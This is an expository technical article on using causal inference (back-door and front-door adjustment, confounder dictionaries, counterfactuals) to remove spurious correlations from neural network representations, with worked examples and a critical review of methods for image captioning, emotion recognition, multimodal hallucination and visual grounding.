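# Causal Inference for Removing Spurious Correlations from Learned Representations

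## Spurious correlations, confounders and interventions

Causal inference is the part of statistics that studies what happens when someone changes a variable, rather than just which variables tend to occur together. Machine-learning researchers have adopted its tools because neural networks commonly learn to use any input feature that correlates with the right answer in the training data, including features that have no effect on the answer. When conditions change, these non-causal features stop predicting the answer and the network's accuracy falls.

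One example comes from visual grounding, where a model takes an image and a phrase, such as "the sheep facing the camera", and draws a box around the thing the phrase describes. Huang, Qin and colleagues (2021), in *Deconfounded Visual Grounding*, found that a grounding model tended to put the box near the centre of the image when the phrase mentioned sheep, even if the right sheep stood elsewhere. Most phrases about sheep in the training data had a target close to the centre, so the model could score well from the word "sheep" alone.

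Spurious correlations in image datasets come partly from photographers' habits. Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) point out in *Recognition in Terra Incognita* that people tend to centre their subjects and photograph animals in typical places. A commercial recognition service labelled a cow on an alpine pasture with 99% confidence but missed a cow on a beach. To study the effect without photographers' habits, Beery and colleagues used camera traps, which are fixed cameras triggered by an animal's heat or movement. Their classifier, trained on images from ten sites, misclassified 19% of new images from those sites and 41% of images from nine other sites in the same region. Cropping each image to the animal reduced these error rates to 8% and 20%. The scenery outside the crop therefore explains only part of the gap. Lighting also differs between sites, and the cropped images still contain some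 background.

Larger models and far more data have not eliminated the problem. In *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*, Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026) tested 194 public vision-language models, which turn images and texts into comparable vectors and classify an image by the closest description. Model size had a rank correlation of 0.68 with accuracy on ImageNet, a standard recognition benchmark. On harder tests, size correlated less with worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on whichever subgroup a model handles worst. The correlation was 0.48 on a hair-colour task with one misleading attribute (gender) and 0.05, statistically indistinguishable from zero, on a task of telling city cars from country cars with two misleading attributes (background and a nearby object). Three models with ImageNet accuracies between 83% and 85% had worst-group accuracies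 of 31%, 74% and 86% on the car task.

The data mattered more. Models trained on one curated collection averaged 79% on the car task, while models trained on an unfiltered collection of similar size averaged 54%. Those averages cover different architectures, which may explain part of the difference, but comparisons within a single architecture also favored the curated data. The largest model in the study has 3.6 billion parameters, so the result is weak evidence about the biggest current assistants. For large models that answer questions about images, *MVI-Bench* (2025) reports that shortcuts remain hard to prevent when training supplies only the right answers without reasons. *SPELUNKA* (2026) still describes vision-language models as prone to spurious correlations, and reports that most methods for finding these correlations need a defined classification task in which to observe the model's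 failures.

### Representations and causal graphs

A representation is the vector of numbers that a network computes from an input and uses for its prediction. A spurious correlation is a statistical link between a feature and the label that can change in new data and does not arise from the feature causing the label. Applying this definition takes some judgement, because whether relying on a feature is a fault can depend on what the program is for. *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a program that predicts a film's star rating from the text of a review and relies partly on the film's genre.

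Ordinary training gives a network no reason to avoid such links, because it minimises the average error over the training examples and rewards any feature that lowers it. The survey *The Clever Hans Mirage* (Ye, Jiang et al., 2026) also reports that spurious features are often simpler than the proper ones, so networks learn them early in training. Traces of them stay in the representation even after the network has learned the better features, which is one reason to work on the representation itself and not only on the final prediction.

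Deciding which correlations are spurious requires a claim about causes. A causal graph is a diagram with an arrow from each variable to every variable it directly causes, and the arrows never form a cycle. A confounder is a common cause of two variables, which makes them correlated even if neither affects the other. For example, hot weather raises both ice cream sales and crime.

### How spurious correlations arise

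A spurious correlation between a feature and the label can arise from a common cause, from selection, or from the label causing the feature. Kaur, Kıcıman and Sharma (2022) distinguish these cases in *Modeling the Data-Generating Process is Necessary for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*.

Product reviews illustrate how a common cause can create a spurious correlation. Veitch and colleagues suppose that people who review books are more cheerful than people who review clothing, and that book buyers also give more "helpful" votes. Cheerful reviews will then get more votes even if cheerfulness doesn't make a review more helpful. In medical imaging, Ye and colleagues describe pneumonia detectors that relied on metal tokens visible in chest X-rays from different hospitals. If one hospital uses a certain token and also treats more pneumonia patients, the hospital is a common cause of the token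 and the diagnosis.

Selection can produce a correlation where the full population has none. Suppose that half of all horror films and half of all romantic comedies are good, and that a data set keeps only films with at least 100 reviews. If every romantic comedy has that many reviews but only the good horror films do, then all the horror films in the data are good but only half of the romantic comedies are, so genre predicts quality. In a causal graph, genre and quality both have arrows pointing into a third variable, "has 100 reviews", and keeping only films with one value of that variable makes its two causes correlated. Statisticians call a variable with two arrows pointing into it a collider.

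In the remaining case, the label causes the feature. *Causal Machine Learning* (Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of the pressure gauge on an espresso machine. The reading predicts the boiler pressure very well, but forcing the needle to zero does not change the pressure. Effects of the label can still be good predictors. The words of a film review, for example, are effects of the reviewer's opinion, and a program should use them to predict the rating. The risk comes from effects that can change, such as the colour of a digit in a data set whose maker tinted each image according to its label. The direction of causation can also be disputed. *Towards Trustworthy and Aligned Machine Learning* (Liu, Chaudhary and Wang, 2023) argues that in image classification it is most natural to say that the pixels cause the human annotator to choose the label.

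Small data sets also produce chance correlations, which fade as the data grow, while the other kinds persist in a sample of any size. The source of a correlation usually cannot be identified from the data alone. Kaur and colleagues give statistical tests that can distinguish between a common cause, selection and an effect of the label under special assumptions, including that every relevant attribute is recorded. In their more general setting, observed data cannot separate the three, so someone who knows how the data were produced has to specify which applies.

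### Interventions and the back-door formula

An intervention, written do(X = x), sets a variable to a value from outside, which removes the influence of its usual causes. Pearl, Glymour and Jewell (2016) note in *Causal Inference in Statistics* that intervening on ice cream sales is unlikely to affect crime. P(crime | sales) and P(crime | do(sales)) are therefore different quantities.

A randomised experiment measures the second quantity directly. Often nobody can run one, and the question is whether data from plain observation will do. Take a graph in which Z causes both X and Y, and X may also cause Y. The joint probability splits into one factor for each variable given its direct causes:

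P(x, y, z) = P(z) P(x | z) P(y | x, z)

Setting X from outside removes the mechanism that used to produce it, which is the factor P(x | z). The other mechanisms carry on as before:

P(y, z | do(x)) = P(z) P(y | x, z)

Summing over the values of Z gives the back-door formula:

P(Y | do(X)) = Σ_z P(Y | X, z) P(z)

Ordinary conditioning gives almost the same expression:

P(Y | X) = Σ_z P(Y | X, z) P(z | X)

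Conditioning on X and back-door adjustment differ only in how they weight the values of Z. Conditioning weights each value by how often it occurs with the given value of X, so X serves as evidence about Z. Back-door adjustment removes this effect by using the overall frequency of each value of Z, which is the same for every X.

The formula holds only under certain conditions on the graph and the data. *Reconciling Causality and Statistics* (2020) states the graphical conditions. No variable in Z may be a direct or indirect effect of X, and Z must block every path between X and Y that begins with an arrow into X (a "back-door" path). Conditioning on a common cause, or on a middle link in a causal chain, blocks a path. A collider blocks a path until we condition on it, which opens the path. Adjusting for every available variable is therefore unsafe. *Revisiting Spurious Correlation in Domain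 Generalization* (2024) warns that a variable can correlate with both the feature and the label without confounding them, and that wrongly adjusting for it can introduce bias.

Adjusting for Z also requires measurements of Z. *Potential Outcome and Directed Acyclic Graph Approaches to Causality* (2019) gives the simplest example of failure, a path X ← U → Y through an unobserved U, which no adjustment for other variables can close. Visual grounding has this problem because no data set records the habits that led photographers to put sheep in the middle of the frame. Some network designs use a confounder dictionary, a list of vectors that stands in for the missing values of Z.

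Finally, every combination of X and z that the formula uses must occur, a requirement statisticians call positivity. If all posed photographs came with queries about sheep, there would be no data on posed photographs with other queries, and P(Y | X, z) would be undefined for those combinations. Positivity is easy to meet with a few yes-or-no variables. But when X is a whole photograph, hardly any value occurs twice, so the adjustment has to rely on a model's predictions for combinations that are not in the data.

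### The sheep example in numbers

Suppose that half of all photographs are posed and half are candid. The query mentions sheep with probability 0.8 if the photograph is posed and 0.2 if it is candid. The target is central with probability 0.9 in a posed photograph and 0.3 in a candid one, whatever the query. Photo type, G, is thus a confounder, and the query has no effect on the position. (In real grounding the words do help to determine the target, because they pick out one object among several. The example leaves that out to isolate the spurious part.) A thousand photographs would on average divide like this:

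| Photo type | Query | Photographs | Target central |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posed | sheep | 400 | 360 |
| Posed | no sheep | 100 | 90 |
| Candid | sheep | 100 | 30 |
| Candid | no sheep | 400 | 120 |

Of the 500 queries about sheep, 390 have a central target, so P(central | sheep) = 0.78. For the other queries the figure is 210 out of 500, or 0.42. The back-door formula replaces the lopsided mix of photo types by the overall half and half:

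P(central | do(sheep)) = 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.60

The calculation for do(no sheep) has the same terms and the same result. The 36-point difference came entirely from the photo type.

One simple predictor answers "central" when the query mentions sheep and "not central" otherwise, and is right 68% of the time on these data. Another always answers "central" and is right 60% of the time. Ordinary training would select the first. If photographers' habits then change so that sheep queries go with candid photographs 80% of the time and posed ones 20%, the observed figures swap. The first predictor is then right only 32% of the time, while the second stays at 60%. The predictor that ignores the spurious link is therefore eight points less accurate before the change and 28 points more accurate after it.

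The adjusted figure also depends on the mix of photo types. If only three photographs in ten were posed, P(central | do(sheep)) would be 0.9 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.48. The query makes no difference to the adjusted figure, whatever the mix. Back-door adjustment removes the dependence on the confounder's link with X, but still averages over the confounder's frequencies in the training data.

Information theory offers another way to measure the link. The entropy of a variable is the average uncertainty about its value, in bits:

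H(Y) = −Σ_y P(y) log₂ P(y)

A fair coin has an entropy of one bit and a foregone conclusion has none. Mutual information is the average amount by which knowing X reduces the uncertainty about Y:

I(X; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | X)

Here H(Y | X) is the entropy of Y within each value of X, averaged over the values of X. In the example, the target is central 60% of the time overall, so its position has an entropy of 0.971 bits. The entropy is 0.760 bits among sheep queries and 0.981 among the others, an average of 0.871. Query and position therefore share about 0.10 bits of information, although the query has no effect on the position. They share no information among posed photographs alone or among candid ones alone.

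Mutual information is symmetric, and it takes the same value whether X causes Y, Y causes X or a third variable causes both. The information bottleneck, a training objective based on mutual information, keeps as little information about the input as possible while keeping what predicts the label. It can therefore keep the word "sheep", which predicts the label in these data, whether or not the word causes the label.

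### Counterfactuals

A counterfactual describes what would have happened in a single case if one variable had been different. Kaddour and colleagues use image editing to illustrate how this differs from an intervention. Intervening on the background when generating images of a given object may produce a varied set of pictures. The counterfactual version of one particular picture should look identical to it except for the background.

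Computing a counterfactual requires a structural causal model, which adds to the graph an equation for each variable, with a noise term for whatever the graph leaves out. We first infer the noise from the observed case, then change the variable in question and rerun the equations with the same noise.

If a posed photograph has a central target and a query about sheep, the target would certainly still have been central had the query not mentioned sheep, because the causal graph has no arrow from query to position. The figure of 0.60 applies to photographs in general, whereas the counterfactual takes into account what happened in this one.

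It is much less clear whether the same photograph would have been central had it been candid. The share of photographs that would be central both when posed and when candid could be as low as 0.2 (0.9 + 0.3 − 1) or as high as 0.3. Dividing by 0.9, the share that are central when posed, gives a probability between 0.22 and 0.33. The graph and all the probabilities above fit every value in that range. Even an experiment that assigned photo types at random would not narrow it; only an assumption about the equations can. The quantity is therefore not identifiable, meaning that the data and the stated assumptions do not determine it uniquely.

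### The data's causal graph and the network's

A trained network is a causal system separate from the process that produced its data. Its inputs cause activations (the numbers inside the network), and the activations cause the output. Machine learning research often treats the two systems as one. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) uses separate symbols for the true features of an object and the inputs given to the algorithm. The true features may have any causal relation to one another. The inputs cause the output, and a tester can set them at will.

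In their smallest example, two features always agree, each is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and an algorithm outputs the first and ignores the second. Observing that the second feature is 1 raises the expected output from 0.5 to 1, because the first must then also be 1. Setting the second feature to 1 while the first varies as usual leaves the expected output at 0.5. A method of explaining predictions that relies on the expected output after observing a feature, rather than after setting it, will give credit to the second feature even though the algorithm never uses it.

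The sheep example can mislead in the opposite way. The data's graph has no arrow from query to position, but a network that has learned the observed frequencies has one from the query to its predicted position. Inserting the word "sheep" raises the probability that the network assigns to the centre from 0.42 to 0.78. The query therefore causes the network's prediction, even though its correlation with position in the data is spurious. Changing a model's input shows what the model depends on but, as *Linking Model Intervention to Causal Interpretation in Model Explanation* (2024) stresses, does not in general show what causes what in the world.

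Researchers can also intervene on a model's internal representations. *MIB* (2025) treats a language model as a causal model whose variables are the individual dimensions of its hidden vectors, and *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) defines an intervention on such a model as replacing a variable's mechanism with a constant. In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) write do(h := h̃) for overwriting a representation h with a chosen value h̃ and letting the rest of the computation run. These experiments are easier to run than experiments on photographers, and they need no back-door adjustment, because the experimenter chooses the value and no hidden cause can influence the choice.

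Even after an intervention, it can be unclear what the altered activations represent. Suppose that pushing the activations in some direction reliably makes a language model refuse requests. Joshi and colleagues argue that this shows the direction can control refusal, but not that the model has an internal variable for refusal, since the same direction may mix several concepts. They annotated 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers and judged that about half could be read as going beyond the evidence. The training data can make the ambiguity impossible to resolve. If sentiment and topic always change together in the examples, a method that learns from those changes cannot recover them as separate variables. The same would hold for "sheep" and "central" in an image collection where every sheep stood in the middle.

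## Back-door adjustment as a network layer

A network that applies the back-door formula usually takes the missing values of Z from a confounder dictionary, which has one entry for each supposed value and may be fixed or learned. *Visual Commonsense R-CNN* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2020) presents an early version that later designs copied.

Their network learns features for objects in photographs. Its training task takes two labelled boxes from one image and predicts the class of the second object from the features of the first. Co-occurrence can mislead the network here. Toilets appear with sinks far more often than with chairs, so the features learned for a toilet may mostly describe the sink beside it. The layer that is meant to prevent this takes four steps to build:

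1. Choose the confounder. Wang and colleagues use the classes of other objects, of which there are 80 in MS-COCO, a collection of everyday photographs.
2. Build the dictionary. An object detector computes a feature vector for every labelled object in the training images. Entry z_i is the average vector for class i, and it stays fixed during training.
3. Combine each entry with the input. A linear layer gives every possible answer a score, f(x, z) = W₁x + W₂z, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities P(y | x, z).
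4. Average these probabilities over the entries, weighting each entry by its overall frequency P(z). The result is the back-door sum.

The last step requires a separate prediction for every entry, which takes a lot of computation when the dictionary is large or the entries enter deep inside a network. Nearly all designs therefore average over the entries first and predict once.

### Moving the average inside the softmax

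The shortcut is called the normalized weighted geometric mean. For a single entry z, the softmax gives

P(y | x, z) = exp f_y(x, z) / Σ_j exp f_j(x, z)

Now take the geometric mean of these probabilities over the entries, with the frequencies as weights:

Π_z P(y | x, z)^P(z) = exp(Σ_z P(z) f_y(x, z)) / C

The number C collects the denominators and is the same for every answer y. Rescaling the probabilities so that they sum to one therefore removes it, and leaves the softmax of the average scores:

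softmax(E_z[f(x, z)])

The algebra is exact up to this point. The next step is approximate because it uses a geometric mean where the back-door formula requires an arithmetic one. The two means agree when every entry leads to the same prediction, in which case no adjustment was needed, and otherwise only by coincidence.

In the sheep example, the arithmetic mean of 0.9 (posed) and 0.3 (candid) is 0.60, and the normalised geometric mean is 0.66. If the posed probability were 0.99, the arithmetic mean would rise to only 0.645, but the normalised geometric mean would rise to 0.87. The shortcut thus gives too much influence to entries that produce very confident predictions.

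A second step replaces the average score with the score of the average entry, f(x, E_z[z]), which is exact if f is linear in z. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, uses the same shortcut for prediction. *An empirical analysis of dropout in piecewise linear networks* (2013) notes that the result equals the geometric mean exactly for a single softmax layer or a fully linear network, and only approximately with nonlinear layers, although it seems to work well in practice. *Dropout with Expectation-linear Regularization* (2016) describes the quality of the approximation in deep networks as largely unknown.

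However, because the layer is linear, using the fixed frequencies P(z) as weights makes the term W₂E_z[z] the same for every image. It is then just a bias term, which ordinary layers already contain. A network for the sheep example would receive the query and a constant. Training compares its output with the observed labels, so the loss is lowest when the network gives sheep queries a 0.78 probability of a central target, the same as without the layer. To reach the adjusted figure of 0.60, we would have to fit the model with each photograph's own type as an input and then average over the types.

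Designers avoid the constant by using attention. An attention layer computes a query vector q from the input, compares it with a key vector k_i computed from each dictionary entry, and gives more weight to close matches:

a_i = softmax_i(q · k_i / √d)

Here d is the length of the vectors. Wang and colleagues compute q from the second object's features and calculate the average as Σ_i a_i P(z_i) z_i. The term now varies between images, but its weights also depend on the image, as they do in ordinary conditioning but not in back-door adjustment.

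### Ways of building the dictionary

Averaging by class requires class labels, so the confounder can include only things that have labels. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that colour, attributes and scene type can also confound, and treat objects as partial evidence of these. For example, a stop sign suggests a traffic scene. They also tried rebuilding the dictionary from the contents of each image, but this made training unstable.

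Clustering can find types of scene without labels. In *Context De-confounded Emotion Recognition*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2023) used it in models that judge a person's emotion from the person and the surroundings. In EMOTIC, one of their data sets, about 40% of the scene categories they examined for anger appeared only in angry images or only in non-angry images. They masked the person in each training image, computed features of the rest with a network trained to recognise places, and grouped these features into 256 clusters. Each dictionary entry is a cluster's mean, and its frequency is the cluster's share of the training images. Adding the module to four existing models raised their mean average precision, a ranking score out of 100, by 2.7 to 3.9 points on EMOTIC.

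What the clusters represent depends on the network that computed the features. When a network trained to recognise objects replaced one trained to recognise scenes, one model's score fell from 30.9 to 28.7, not far above the 27.9 it had without the module.

A third approach learns the entries. *Deconfounded Image Captioning* (Yang, Zhang and Cai, 2020) runs a dictionary-learning algorithm over the image features of the whole training set to obtain a small number of representative vectors. At each word of the caption, attention weights these vectors by their similarity to a summary of the words so far. Learning the entries requires no labels or choice of scene categories, but nothing identifies which variable's values they are supposed to represent.

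### Front-door adjustment

Yang, Zhang and Cai treat the data set that someone else used to pre-train the image encoder as the confounder. That data set is usually unavailable when the captioning model is trained. Causal inference can handle an unobserved confounder by using a mediator, a variable M on the causal path from X to Y. M must carry the whole effect of X on Y, and the confounder must affect M only through X.

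The method splits the effect in two. No back-door path connects X and M, so the effect of X on M is just P(m | x). M and Y do share a back-door path, which runs through X and the hidden confounder, but X is observed and adjusting for it blocks the path. Joining the two parts gives the front-door formula:

P(Y | do(X = x)) = Σ_m P(m | x) Σ_x′ P(Y | m, x′) P(x′)

In the inner sum, x′ runs over all the values of X in the data, whatever value the current case has.

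The captioning network uses 9,590 short facts from ConceptNet, a database of common knowledge, as its mediator, such as "apple is red". For each word, one attention module retrieves facts that fit the image, in place of the sum over m, and another averages the dictionary of training-image features, in place of the sum over x′. The network then uses the geometric-mean shortcut to predict the word in a single pass. The second step of the shortcut requires a linear embedding layer. The network's embedding layer is nonlinear, but Yang, Zhang and Cai report that the results improved anyway.

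One measure of bias was the share of captions that mention an object absent from the image. This share was 13.7% for the original captioner, 12.3% with the facts alone and 10.5% with both the facts and the image dictionary. A back-door version with a dictionary of 80 object words reached 11.2%. The complete model, which also adjusts for the key words used to select the facts, reached 10.2%.

The front-door conditions probably do not hold here. The people who wrote the reference captions never saw the retrieved facts, so these facts cannot mediate the picture's effect on those captions. They mediate only its effect on the network's output.

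*Confounder Identification-free Causal Visual Feature Learning* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) uses the network's internal features as the mediator, which creates a different problem. The inner sum requires the label of one image given the features of a different one. This combination can't occur because an image completely determines its features, so positivity fails and the missing term can't be estimated from the data. Li and colleagues supply it with a rule of their own, updating the network's parameters on other training images and taking its new prediction for the current image. They reject the simpler option of feeding in both images' features because the network could learn to ignore the second set.

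Later work usually implements both sums as attention. *Cross-Modal Causal Relational Reasoning for Event-Level Visual Question Answering* (2022) does this for video question answering, and *Vision-and-Language Navigation via Causal Learning* (2024) does it for agents that follow directions in everyday language. A module in *Debiased Multimodal Personality Understanding through Dual Causal Intervention* (2026) uses one dictionary for the mediator and another for the inputs.

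### Multimodal language models

Researchers have since added the same layers to language models that accept images. These models sometimes describe objects that are not in the image, often ones that commonly appear alongside an object that is in it. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025) examined LLaVA, an open model of this kind, in *Causal-LLaVA*. In the image encoder's output, the average vector for "dining table" was well separated from those of the ten objects that most often appear with tables. A trained component called the projector then translates image features for the language model. In the projector's output, the vectors formed a tight cluster.

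Hu and colleagues added attention over a confounder dictionary to the projector and to the language model's last layer. Each entry is the average representation of one object class, taken from 5,000 training instances and computed by a briefly trained ordinary version of the model. The last layer has separate dictionaries for image and text.

The share of captions with an absent object fell from 33.0% to 30.9% in the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA and from 30.3% to 28.2% in the 13-billion one. In the stronger LLaVA-1.5 it fell only from 52.1% to 51.4%. Accuracy on yes-or-no questions about whether an object is present rose by about one point or less. The largest gain was on a general perception test, where the 13-billion model rose from 711 to 872, but LLaVA-1.5 rose from 1,509 to 1,522. These improvements are small for a method meant to remove the cause of the error. Hu and colleagues also say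 they made the weights depend on the model's hidden state to keep the average from collapsing into a static vector.

Several successors appeared in 2026. *Dual Causal Inference* (2026), on questions about medical images, keeps confounder dictionaries for observable confounders and adds an instrumental variable, one that affects the outcome only through the input, for the rest. Tan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Decoding for Hallucination-Resistant Multimodal Large Language Models*, dropped the dictionary. Their confounder z is the set of objects in the image, and the variable they intervene on is the text x that the model has already written. Having written "knife", a model may come to expect a fork. With S for the image, they compute

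P(y | S, do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | S, x, z) P(z | S)

An object detector supplies P(z | S) from the image alone, so earlier words no longer serve as evidence about which objects are present. Tan and colleagues fine-tune a copy of the model with the detector's output as an extra input. They then push its predictions further from those of the original model, because they assume fine-tuning has moved it only part of the way to an ideal model. In their experiments, they feed in the detector's probabilities directly instead of summing over sets of objects, which again moves an average inside a nonlinear network.

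With LLaVA-1.5, the share of captions that mentioned absent objects fell from 29.6% to 5.3%, compared with 7.4% for the best competing method. Using the fine-tuned copy alone lowered the share to 10.8%, and pushing away from the original lowered it to 18.1% when the fine-tuned copy had no detector input. Much of the gain therefore comes from the detector, a second, separately trained vision system. Accuracy on yes-or-no questions barely changed, rising from 78.8% to 79.8% on the hardest set and staying at 89.0% on the easiest.

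Caption scores can also improve just because captions mention fewer objects. In one failed variant of Causal-LLaVA, the share of captions that mentioned an absent object fell from 29.5% to 16.1%, but the share of real objects mentioned also fell, from 50% to 18%.

Other recent methods intervene on attention. *Causally-Grounded Dual-Path Attention Intervention for Object Hallucination Mitigation in LVLMs* (2025) reweights attention to image and text. *ViD* (2026), which targets gender bias, blocks some attention connections and treats this as deleting arrows from the causal graph. Blocking a connection deletes an arrow in the network's graph, but it doesn't change the process that produced the training data.

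### Adjustment or extra capacity

A dictionary layer adds parameters and often brings in features from another trained network. Either could raise accuracy without any adjustment for a confounder. The layer's form doesn't show that it adjusts for one either. *Towards Single-Source Domain Generalized Object Detection via Causal Visual Prompts* (2025) argues that a cross-attention layer can simulate back-door adjustment, with its keys representing confounder values. If so, many networks not designed for causal inference contain a layer of the right form.

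Ablations, which remove or replace one component at a time, are more informative. The captioning column below comes from Wang and colleagues and uses CIDEr-D, a measure of agreement with human captions. The other two columns give mean average precision on EMOTIC for two of the models that Yang, Chen and colleagues extended. In the first row, the captioning result uses features trained on plain co-occurrence, and the emotion results use the models without the added module.

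| Version | Captioning | Emotion, EMOT-Net | Emotion, EmotiCon |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | 128.6 | 27.9 | 35.3 |
| Random dictionary | 127.5 | 26.6 | 35.1 |
| Frequencies only, no attention | 128.9 | 30.1 | 38.5 |
| Attention only, no frequencies | – | 30.6 | 39.1 |
| Full layer | 131.6 | 30.9 | 39.1 |

The random dictionary has as many entries as the real one but no meaningful content. Its poor results show that extra parameters alone do not produce the gain, which is evidence against the simplest form of the capacity objection. But random vectors can also hurt performance, because they add noise that the unmodified model never receives. Across three data sets, the random version of the emotion module scored below the unmodified model in five of six comparisons. A real dictionary can also beat a random one simply because it contains useful information about scenes, whether or not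 scenes are a confounder.

The row without attention is the closest to the back-door formula because its weights are the overall frequencies. In captioning, this version gains 0.3 points over plain co-occurrence, while the full layer gains 3.0. On a question-answering test, it scores 67.2%, compared with 67.4% for plain co-occurrence. Such small differences are expected if this version of the layer only adds a constant.

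The emotion results are more surprising, because a version that adds the same vector to every image keeps 72% of the full gain with EMOT-Net and 84% with EmotiCon. A constant vector carries no information about a particular scene, so most of the improvement must come from something else, perhaps the extra linear layer that the module places before the classifier. Removing the frequencies, the only part specific to back-door adjustment, lowers performance by at most 0.3 points on this data set.

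Shuffling the dictionary would be a weak test because attention ignores the order of the entries. A shuffle would only pair entries with the wrong frequencies, which have little effect on the result. A better control would use a dictionary of equally informative vectors unrelated to the suspected confounder.

The choice of test data matters at least as much. As in the sheep example, a method that removes a useful correlation should usually lose some accuracy on test images from the same collection as the training images. The captioning and emotion gains in the table all come from such images, so they are weak evidence of adjustment. Counting how often captions mention objects that aren't in the image is more relevant, because guessing from co-occurrence produces such errors. With one captioning model, 8.8% of captions mentioned an absent object when the model used Wang and colleagues' features,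 compared with 10.4% for features trained on plain co-occurrence.

### Whether a dictionary can stand for a cause of the input

The back-door formula does not allow adjustment for effects of the input. Features computed from an image are effects of that image, so a dictionary built from them seems to be ruled out.

A fixed dictionary can't confound anything, because a confounder has to vary from case to case. So it isn't enough to reply that a new image has no effect on the dictionary, even though this is true of an average over thousands of training images. A pre-training data set can't be a confounder either, since it is the same for every image the finished encoder processes. The dictionary entry that applies does vary between images, but an attention layer determines this from the image itself.

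It is more defensible to read the entries as proxies. A photographer's choice of place affects both the background and the subject, and a cluster of backgrounds is a noisy record of that choice. Adjusting for a noisy record generally removes only part of the confounding. The record can also contain information the model is supposed to use. When Yang, Chen and colleagues left the person unmasked while building their dictionary, EMOT-Net's score fell from 30.9 to 29.9, which they attribute to traces of the person in the entries.

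Wang and colleagues say some entries may be colliders, and adjusting for a collider would create a spurious correlation. They used a separate network, trained on synthetic examples of cause and effect, to discard training samples with strong signs of colliders. This filter changed the captioning score by 0.1 points. They caution that the network may be unreliable on real image features, so the small change is weak evidence about whether the entries are causes.

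The causal order is easier to defend in the method of Tan and colleagues because they intervene on text that the model wrote. The model processed the image before writing each word, so its beliefs about the objects could influence the text. Tan and colleagues suspect that earlier words also alter the model's beliefs about the image. If so, adjusting for those beliefs would break the back-door condition. The detector's output avoids this problem because the detector never receives the text, but that output is only a proxy for the language model's beliefs at the time of writing.

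## Visual grounding: separating the words of a query from typical positions

Visual grounding means finding the image region that a phrase describes. *Towards Understanding Visual Grounding in Vision-Language Models* (Pantazopoulos and Özyiğit, 2025) lists uses that range from answering questions about small details to controlling agents in simulated and real environments.

The standard datasets are RefCOCO, RefCOCO+ and RefCOCOg. Their images and boxes come from MS-COCO, and people wrote phrases describing the objects in the boxes. The phrases average about 3.6 words in the first two datasets and 8.4 in RefCOCOg. RefCOCO and RefCOCO+ each have a test set of images with several people (testA) and another of images with several objects of other kinds (testB). A predicted box usually counts as correct if its overlap with the true box is at least half the total area the two boxes cover.

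### Word biases and their causal graph

Huang and colleagues found many such cases besides sheep. People described as "standing" were usually near the centre, perhaps because photographers tend to make a standing person their subject. Phrases containing "corner of" were mostly paired with small boxes in the training data, and the model drew too small a box when the target was larger.

The causal graph has four variables: the image X, the query R, the location L of the target and an unseen confounder G. The image and the query both cause the location, and G causes all three. For example, photographers' habit of taking pictures of horses on grass would influence what the images show, which words the queries use and where the bounding boxes lie.

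Two back-door paths connect the query to the location: R ← G → X → L and R ← G → L. A grounding model always receives the image, and conditioning on X blocks the first path. The second path does not pass through X, so it stays open. Even with the image given, the wording of the query remains evidence about G, and G is evidence about the location. Huang and colleagues therefore adjust for G:

P(L | do(R), X) = Σ_g P(L | R, X, g) P(g)

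For this graph, the exact formula weights each value of G by P(g | X), because the image X is also evidence about G. The image also has its own open back-door path, X ← G → L, which the paper leaves aside on the grounds that it is common to all visual recognition.

The arrow from G to L is doubtful. If a phrase refers to exactly one object in an image, the image and the phrase together determine the location. G can then influence only details, such as how tightly an annotator drew the box, and P(L | R, X) is already the right quantity to estimate. A network that puts every sheep in the middle has failed to learn that quantity, perhaps because the word "sheep" is an easier clue to use than the animal's pose. Adjusting for G would not correct this failure.

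The arrow from R to L also reverses the order in which the datasets were made. Annotators drew the boxes first, and people then wrote phrases for them. The location therefore causes the phrase, and changing the phrase would not move the box. The graph better describes someone who reads a phrase and then looks for the object.

### The Referring Expression Deconfounder

Since nobody recorded G, Huang and colleagues infer a substitute confounder, a variable computed from observed data and used in place of the unobserved one. Their method, the Referring Expression Deconfounder (RED), needs only the queries:

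1. Run each training query through BERT, a pre-trained language model whose weights stay frozen. BERT returns a vector of 768 numbers for each word, and RED averages these vectors over the query.
2. Train an auto-encoder, a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it. This one compresses the average to 64 numbers, which serve as the substitute confounder.
3. Compress all the training queries and group the results into 10 clusters with k-means, an algorithm that assigns each point to the nearest cluster centre. The 10 centres form a fixed confounder dictionary.
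4. Train the grounding model with an attention layer. The layer takes the language features r as its query, a dictionary entry g as its key and r again as its values. RED averages the results for the 10 entries, with a weight of 1/10 each, and the grounding model uses this average in place of its original language features.

The appendix spells out the attention with the roles of query and key reversed. The layer compares entry i with each word vector r_k and gives the word a weight α_ik, and these weights sum to one over the words. The output is

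r′ = (1/10) Σ_i Σ_k α_ik r_k = Σ_k w_k r_k

where w_k is the average of the ten weights for word k. The values come from r in either version, so the output is a reweighted r and the dictionary acts only through the attention weights. Given "sheep facing the camera", RED can move weight from "sheep" to "camera". It cannot add the information that a photograph is posed.

This differs greatly from the back-door formula. The part of the network that predicts the box receives r′ and the image but never a dictionary entry, so it cannot make a separate prediction for each value of the confounder, although the geometric-mean shortcut is supposed to make separate predictions unnecessary. The weights are also 1/10 regardless of cluster size, whereas the formula requires frequencies. Training still rewards the network for using any link between "sheep" and the centre that remains in r′.

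### Results and ablations

Huang and colleagues added RED to several grounding models of the time. The largest gain was on RefCOCOg, where RED raised the test accuracy of a simple one-stage detector from 61.56% to 69.51%. A one-stage detector predicts the box directly, without first proposing candidate objects.

Stronger models gained less from RED. The original MCN, which also learns to outline the target, scored 80.08% on RefCOCO validation. Its accuracy fell to 78.93% with the frozen BERT that RED requires, and adding RED raised it only to 79.23%. The original MCN beat the version with RED on three of the eight evaluation sets across the three RefCOCO datasets.

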